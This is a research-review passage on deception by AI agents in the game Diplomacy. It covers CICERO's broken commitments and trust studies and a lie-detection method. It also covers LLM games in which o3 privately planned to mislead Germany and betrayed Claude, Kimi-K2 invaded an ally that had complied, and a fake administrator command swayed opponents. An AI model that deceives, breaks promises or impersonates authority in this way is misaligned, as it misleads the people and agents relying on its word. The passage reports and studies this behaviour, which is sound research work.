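In Meta's films, Goff credits much of CICERO's success to its honesty and its handling of allies. Data from the 2022 league can't show whether he is right, because Meta's team didn't ask players which messages they believed or what they had planned before CICERO talked to them. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and recorded both.

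Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO played the other powers. The human players came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn. Unlike the league's players, they knew they were facing bots. They played for more than 200 hours in total. CICERO sent 20,270 of the games' 27,665 messages.

### Turning messages into promises

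Software can check a promise only if it can identify the promised move, and players rarely spell this out. "I will support you there" leaves out the unit and the place because the reader can see them on the map. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators translate 8,878 utterances from older games into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. Half of the utterances contained no plan for a move, and only 598 gave all the details. The researchers trained a parser on these translations and ran it on the new games.

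Suppose Germany agrees to move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden. If Germany doesn't then order that move, the software counts a broken commitment. To measure persuasion, the researchers also needed to know what Germany had planned before the talks, so people entered their planned moves before each negotiation, and the researchers logged CICERO's intents. If England suggested Sweden, and Germany went there without having planned to, England had persuaded Germany. People and CICERO each tried to persuade other players in about 8% of their messages.

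| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than people did, as Goff would expect, but it also wrote about twice as many messages. It broke nearly as many commitments per game as a human player did, about 1.3 compared with 1.4. These counts are rough. Experts who checked 4,792 messages agreed with 20 of the 39 that the software had flagged, and found 8 that it had missed.

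The software also can't distinguish a lie from a changed plan, because it compares messages only with the final orders. One person playing England wrote that they were holding London and marked the message as true, but then moved their army to Edinburgh, which the software counted as a broken commitment. Wongkamjan and colleagues accept such cases as deception because the listener ends up misinformed either way, which puts them closer to Park and colleagues than to Goff. To test Goff's claim that CICERO meant its messages, they would have had to compare each message with CICERO's plan when it was sent. They had logged intents, but used them only to measure persuasion. The software also misses the silences and false apologies that Markus Zijlstra described to Dharna and colleagues, since neither contains a promise about a move.

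### Did people trust CICERO?

Goff's argument depends on other players noticing honesty and rewarding it with trust. In these games, people suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They caught only five of the 45 lies that people told one another. By the end of a game they could identify the bots fairly reliably, so some of the suspicion may have been about bots in general. In 42 survey responses collected after the games, players agreed 7 times that the AI players had communicated transparently and 19 times that the humans had.

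People also reported lying more to CICERO, in 5.3% of their messages to it compared with 2.0% of those to other people. The researchers link this to a belief that CICERO doesn't hold grudges, which would make it safer to lie to.

CICERO was also only about half as good as humans at persuading people. That is a poor result for a program that supposedly succeeds because of how it handles allies, though it might have done better in the league, where nobody knew it was a bot.

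### Strategy or talk?

CICERO still won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. With every power, it also averaged more centres than the humans did, though its lead ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

To find out how much talking helped, the researchers ran another 180 games with only copies of CICERO, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. In a third of the games, the three wrote normal English. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest the software sent random messages from old games. Allowing only messages about game actions worked best, but it gained just 0.2 centres over random messages (error range −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres.

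Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO won by strategy and had not mastered communication. Their evidence is strong for games CICERO played against itself but weaker for games with people, because they had planned but not yet run games in which people would face a CICERO with restricted messages.

Strategy and negotiation also overlap, since a player can win trust with moves alone. Zijlstra recalled playing Austria in a no-press game in which Diplodocus, another Meta bot, played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, usually an act of war, but then kept supporting his units for no tactical reason. He took this as an offer to work together and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

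Human players who talk more do seem to do better. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the tactics in about 4,000 human games. Players who discussed moves or built rapport more often tended to gain more centres that year, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.20. These correlations are modest, and success may lead to more talk rather than result from it, because a player in a strong position may find more partners willing to talk.

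### Offers too good to be true

CICERO's strategic skill can also help expose other players' lies. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan's group used its estimates of how good a position is for each player to find suspicious offers. Suppose Italy promises to attack Munich if France moves its army out of Burgundy. The software calculates three numbers:

- the bait, which is how much France gains by accepting if Italy keeps its word
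- the switch, which is how much worse off France is if it accepts and Italy breaks its word
- the edge, which is how much Italy gains if France accepts while Italy follows a different plan.

A classifier combines these with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages from human games, it flagged 20, of which 19 were lies, and missed 61 other lies. The senders had marked their own lies, so this test does separate lies from changed plans. Meta's game records have no such marks, so reviewers checked the flagged messages by comparing promises with final orders. They confirmed 73%, but some of these could be changed plans.

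### Language models without special training

By 2025, general-purpose language models could also play full-press games from written instructions alone. That June, Alex Duffy launched *AI Diplomacy*, a series of games streamed by the media and software company Every. Eighteen models took part, seven per game, and each could send up to five messages per negotiation phase.

OpenAI's o3 was the clear winner over 15 games, according to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?*, which calls it ChatGPT 3. It once wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was ready to "exploit German collapse". In another game, it offered Anthropic's Claude a four-way draw to get it to abandon Gemini, then eliminated Claude and won. The diary is better evidence of a planned lie than anything in CICERO's public records, provided that it reflects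 how o3 chose its moves. The Claude models preferred peace "even when it meant certain defeat", in the words of Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*

The people who ran the games picked these highlights. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic test. Its software gives a model the board as text, with each unit's legal moves and nearest enemies, so that even small models can finish a game. The tested model plays France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Each turn has three rounds of messages, and play stops after the game year 1925. The score adds up years survived, supply centres held at the end and a bonus for an early win. The 2025 preprint lists scores for twelve models, from 29.4 for Gemma-3-12B to 41.2 for o3.

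Prompts made a large difference to how the models played. Many models ordered most of their units to hold, or stay in place, so the researchers wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts, the last of which included "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%, and Devstral-Small went from winning three of ten games as France to winning nine. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that aggressive prompting turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender", while Claude Sonnet 4 was strong without it.

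A model's apparent character in these games therefore depends partly on its instructions. Even the baseline prompts included instructions to "expand aggressively" and, after each negotiation, to note any agreements and "whether you intend to fulfil them", which comes close to suggesting that the model could break them.

### Did the models that deceived do better?

According to Every, the best models learned to lie. To measure this, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify promises in eight games for each of four models and judge whether the next orders kept them. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. These figures aren't comparable with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, including the many that contain no promise. Some broken promises were probably mistakes rather than lies, because the game rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders as invalid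 and GPT-4o counted promised support that never came as a betrayal.

Models that broke more promises didn't clearly score higher. Kimi-K2 scored 40.6 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 39.5, a difference within the margin of error. Mistral-Small broke roughly 46% of its promises, judging by its rates for each type of promise, and scored only 31.1.

It is also unclear whether o3 won because it lied. When Duffy and colleagues repeated the test without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. They suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, which is surprising given how ruthless it was in the public games.

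Lying did help in an experiment where Turkey had one negotiation phase to win over six players, all run by Mistral-Small, that considered it an enemy. Lies improved a player's attitude in 11% of attempts, and a fake command from an administrator did so in 31%. Sincere apologies also did much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which barely worked. The experiment ended after that phase, so the lies had no time to backfire.

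Newer studies of language models use other games. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game announced their next moves. Of these announcements, 44% didn't match what the agents then did when the rules didn't permit lying, compared with 65% when the rules allowed it. This measure has the same weakness as the one for CICERO, since an agent may have changed its plan. It also counts threats that agents never carried out as lies. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) sorts broken promises by who benefits, because breaking one can leave everyone better off. It finds that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

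### AI opponents and human trust

Goff is not known to have commented publicly on the language models that came after CICERO. His argument relies on players turning against a liar, which an AI opponent may not do. In Duffy's games, when a model chooses its orders, it is given its own notes and recent messages but not the full record of the talks, so an old lie that it didn't write down can be missing.

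Weak opponents also make betrayal less risky. In one game from the preprint, Kimi-K2 played France and demanded concessions from Italy, played by Devstral-Small. Italy complied fully, and Kimi-K2 invaded anyway. Against o3, Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire and was soon out of the game. A model that gains by lying to Devstral-Small might gain much less by lying to an experienced human.

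Other AI opponents trust so little that a player loses nothing by lying. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a two-player war game. They sent many diplomatic messages but accepted a peace offer only once. Honesty is also less useful in this game than in Diplomacy because there is no third player to ally with.
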